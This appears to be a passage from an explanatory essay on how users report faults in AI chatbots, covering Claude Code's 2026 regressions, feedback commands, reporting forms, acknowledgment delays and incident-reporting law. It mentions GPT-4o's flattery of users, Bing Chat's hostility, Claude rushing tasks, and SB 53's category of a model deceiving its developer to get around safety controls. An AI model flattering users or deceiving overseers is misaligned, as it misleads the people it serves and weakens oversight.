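Few users will do all this, but even a short report is useful if it includes the conversation's identifier. In April 2026 a user told Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, that Claude was rushing to finish tasks even at high effort. Cherny, posting as bcherny, asked the user to submit the next bad session through the program's feedback command and post the identifier, "to make it actionable". When another user posted identifiers, Cherny could see the effort setting of every request and which turns had involved no reasoning. The user could not easily have identified those turns, because Claude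 Code hid the reasoning by default.

Without an identifier, the details of the product matter more. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI faults and consulted 49 experts. Developers said they needed to know the model, its version, the user's location and how the user had reached the model, for example through a website, an API or another company's product. Most of the forms had a field only for the model's name. Recipients of reports also wanted to know whether the fault was already public, but only two forms covered this.

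Users should never attach sexual images of children to a report, even if an AI made them, because possessing or sending such images can be a crime. They should contact the appropriate authorities instead, but few of the 12 systems explained this.

### Why public posts stall

When a user posts a screenshot on Reddit, the conversation may still be on the developer's servers, but its engineers may not have permission to open it. Willison, in *Anthropic*, quotes the company's account of the Claude faults of 2025, according to which privacy controls limit engineers' access to conversations, "in particular when those interactions are not reported to us as feedback". These controls protect users, but if someone complains only on a forum, engineers may be unable to see the best evidence of the fault.

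Vague complaints about a new fault are also hard to distinguish from the usual complaints. Suppose a company gets about 400 complaints about quality in an ordinary week, and the total typically varies by 20 in either direction by chance. A new fault that adds 30 complaints would raise the total to 430, which would hardly stand out. But if all 30 people report that the chatbot forgets instructions, and only five people report this in an ordinary week, the rise from 5 to 35 would be obvious.

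Anthropic had difficulty identifying the cause of faults from user reports in both 2025 and 2026. According to InfoQ, the company described the 2025 complaints as "a confusing mix of reports that didn't point to any single cause". Its evaluations didn't reveal the problem either, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes.

Both times, Anthropic credited users with helping to find the faults. In a September 2025 status notice, it thanked them for "detailed community reports". In April 2026, it said that people who used the feedback command or posted specific, reproducible examples had allowed it to identify and fix the problems. But it did not say which reports led to which fixes, so outsiders can't tell how much the forum posts contributed.

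### What feedback buttons send

According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, the feedback command in Claude Code sends the company a copy of the whole conversation, including code, which it keeps for five years. The command can also open a public issue on GitHub. A user who answers the program's "How is Claude doing this session?" survey sends only a rating, unless they agree in a second question to upload the transcript. An engineer could learn almost nothing about the fault from a bad rating alone.

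Some users can't send feedback so easily, because the command is off by default for customers who reach Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. Others may not want to. Anthropic's *Is my data used for training* says that when someone gives a thumbs up or down in its commercial products, the company stores the entire related conversation. For consumer accounts, *Is my data used for model training* says the company may keep feedback for up to five years and train models on it, after removing the link to the user's ID. Someone who has discussed an illness or an employer's secret code may reasonably refuse. They can instead try to trigger the same fault in a small made-up project and send that.

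Earlier results can also be deleted before a user notices a fault. Claude Code keeps transcripts on the user's computer for 30 days by default, so someone who notices a gradual decline in the second month may have no earlier transcripts to compare. The developer whose logs were used for the audit of 6,852 sessions advised other users to raise the limit to a year.

### The objection that customers are doing the testing

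The invented report took 30 sessions. At five minutes of attention each, the programmer did two and a half hours of unpaid work on a product they pay for. One user who answered Cherny's request posted five identifiers and called the process "an absolute chore" because Claude kept getting the commands for resuming old sessions wrong. Another complained that when a change disrupts a customer's business, the customer is told "you're just using it incorrectly".

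LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) adds that customers often don't know what to test. Kris Kang, a product head at the software company JetBrains, says that when a company doesn't announce its changes, developers have to guess whether the fault lies in their code, their prompt, the model or the tools around it. Many customers may then spend hours ruling out the same causes. The company could save them much of that work by publishing a dated list of its changes.

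Developers do need some help from customers, because they can't anticipate every way that people use a product. Many kinds of tests missed Anthropic's bug in idle sessions. But the company found the harm from its limit on answer length by running a broader set of its own evaluations, which it could have done before the release. So the objection is much stronger for the length limit than for the idle-session bug.

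Anthropic reset all subscribers' usage limits on April 23, which made up for some of the allowance they had wasted but not for their time. Rajesh Jethwa, chief technology officer of the consultancy Digiterre, told LeadDev that developers most value updates during an incident, even before the company knows the cause. A customer who saw such an update would at least know that other people had the same problem.

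### How long acknowledgment took

The table shows the time from the first known public reports to the developer's first public acknowledgment. The start dates are much less certain than the end dates.

| Case | First known reports | Acknowledgment | Delay | Uncertainty about the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat's hostility | November 23, 2022 | February 15, 2023 | 84 days | The first complaint may concern a different model. Counting from the r/bing posts gives about 3 days. |
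| GPT-4o's flattery | April 18, 2025 | April 25, 2025 | 7 days | Some users blamed an update on March 27, which would give up to 29 days. |
| Claude's server bugs | Late August 2025 | September 9, 2025 | About 2 weeks | Complaints were widespread by late August, but the first bug began on August 5. |
| Claude Code's faults | Early March 2026 | April 6 in part, April 23 in full | About 1 month, then 7 weeks | Nobody has identified the first post, and one user's logs suggest a decline in February. |

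The late-August date comes from The Decoder. The end of that delay is also slightly uncertain, because Anthropic mentioned in its September 9 notice an incident it had opened the week before. For Claude Code, the partial acknowledgment is Cherny's comment that the model seemed to be reasoning too little on some turns.

GPT-4o's flattery was easy to recognize, and OpenAI had given the update to everyone within two days. Claude Code had three separate faults that affected different users at different times. This probably explains part of the difference in delay, but four cases are too few to show a general rule. The table also includes only faults that the developer eventually confirmed, so the typical delay may be longer.

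### Users who investigate together

People can share the work of testing. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) examines how users investigate algorithms they encounter in daily life. In one case, a researcher named Madland posted a picture of himself and a Black colleague on Twitter, which automatically cropped it to show only Madland. Other users tried their own pictures and posted evidence for and against racial bias. Twitter said it had tested the system for bias before using it.

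Shen and colleagues divide these investigations into four stages. Someone notices a problem, other people hear about it, users propose and test explanations, and ideally someone fixes it. Many forum threads about chatbots seem to stop at the second stage, with hundreds of people agreeing that something is wrong.

Users can also recognize problems that a company's testers don't think to look for. Shen and colleagues describe a team that spent months removing gender and racial biases from software that captions images. After the release, the team learned that the software was labeling mosques and synagogues as "churches".

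Readers of r/ClaudeAI could investigate a fault in the same way. One person could test short conversations, another long ones, and a third an older version, provided that they all posted their failures to reproduce the fault as well as their successes. This would be harder than testing Twitter's cropping, because a chatbot's answers vary by chance and may depend on each user's memory and settings. But a forum suits this work because anyone can join the same day, and users can correct mistaken explanations and compare results, which a private feedback button doesn't let them do.

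### Turning separate reports into action

Shared testing depends on enough people finding a fault interesting. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* points out that GPT-4o's flattery was unusually suited to going viral because it affected many kinds of users and produced funny examples. A fault that affects a small group or is dull to read about may never attract attention.

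The paper proposes a permanent system in which people report their experiences with a particular product, and the organization running the system looks for patterns and acts on them. In its hypothetical example for ChatGPT, OpenAI would collect transcripts and users' notes, then withdraw a model if the reports showed widespread, dangerous sycophancy. On a forum such as r/ChatGPT, nobody is obliged to act, however many people post about the same fault.

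Developers need to act on patterns across complaints as well as answer each one. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards complaints to banks, which must respond. Academics have found worrying trends in the bureau's complaint database, but according to the paper, no known enforcement or new law has resulted from them. In a study the paper describes, researchers looked for patterns in clinicians' written feedback on software that writes up doctors' appointments. They found that the software tended to make mistakes about medicines that patients must take on a schedule. A hospital could warn its staff about that, though a post about it would be unlikely to go viral.

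A developer that runs the system knows when it updated the product and can fix the fault, but it can also keep the findings to itself. An outside group that runs the system can publish its findings, but it usually knows little about the product's changes and may run out of money. To the authors' knowledge, no public system of this kind is in mainstream use for AI.

### Disclosing flaws to several companies

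Security researchers often report a weakness privately so that the company can fix it before criminals learn of it. AI developers have adopted similar channels, but Longpre and colleagues found that many AI researchers didn't know about the ones at OpenAI and Anthropic. The 12 reporting systems they compared had 7 to 53 fields to fill in, and only three accepted anonymous reports. Many developers' programs cover mainly security weaknesses, so a report that a chatbot has become forgetful may not qualify.

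FLARE-AI is an attempt at a common form for reporting flaws in AI systems. It has six required fields and up to 30 in all, and covers any flaw, including undesirable effects unrelated to security. A user can download the report without sending it to anyone, or send it to several developers and databases at once. Sending it to several developers is useful when the same prompt defeats the safeguards of several companies' models, because developers rarely seem to share such reports with competitors. The form doesn't oblige a developer to reply, though, and its creators have yet to measure whether it leads to faster fixes.

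*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes coordination centers that would route reports by label. Meta could subscribe to "Llama 3.3", for example, and receive every report about that model. The paper also calls for legal protection for people who test AI systems in good faith.

Private disclosure is better when a public post would teach others to cause harm, as with a prompt that extracts dangerous instructions. Secrecy has little benefit when the fault is flattery or forgetfulness, and a public post lets other users check their own conversations. In those cases, a user can send the conversation to the developer and also post its identifier with a prompt that anyone can try.

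Incident databases provide a more lasting record than forum threads, which users may delete. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor also organize cases so that people can search and count them, which is difficult with threads. But they mostly collect news stories, so a fault may not appear there until a journalist reports it. Their entries also range from chatbots to police use of facial recognition, and generally can't show how a particular model behaves.

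### What companies must report by law

Neither of the two main sets of rules covers ordinary complaints about quality. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They have 15 days from discovering the incident, according to the National Law Review, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

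The law defines an incident narrowly. The definition includes a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* puts the threshold for a catastrophic risk at fifty deaths or a billion dollars in damage. A chatbot that flatters its users or forgets their instructions falls far short of this definition.

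Members of the public can also report incidents, through a portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. A report must include the date, a short description and the reasons the event qualifies, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack. An ordinary user's report therefore counts only if it describes an incident of this severity. These reports are much less open than a forum because the law exempts them from California's public records act, according to LegiScan's *Bill Text*. The state's first annual report on the incidents it has reviewed is due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

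In the European Union, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that they may also show it in other ways, and that enforcement began in August 2026. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), companies that sign the code's safety chapter must watch outside sources such as news reports and incident databases, and give users a clear way to report serious incidents. They must notify the authorities of a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on its severity, and send updates every four weeks until they resolve it.

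The AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes a death or serious harm to someone's health, so it can cover harm to a single person. A complaint that Claude Code writes worse programs would not normally qualify. A Reddit post about a relative who went to the hospital after months of delusional conversations with a chatbot might lead to a report if the company found evidence that its model had contributed.
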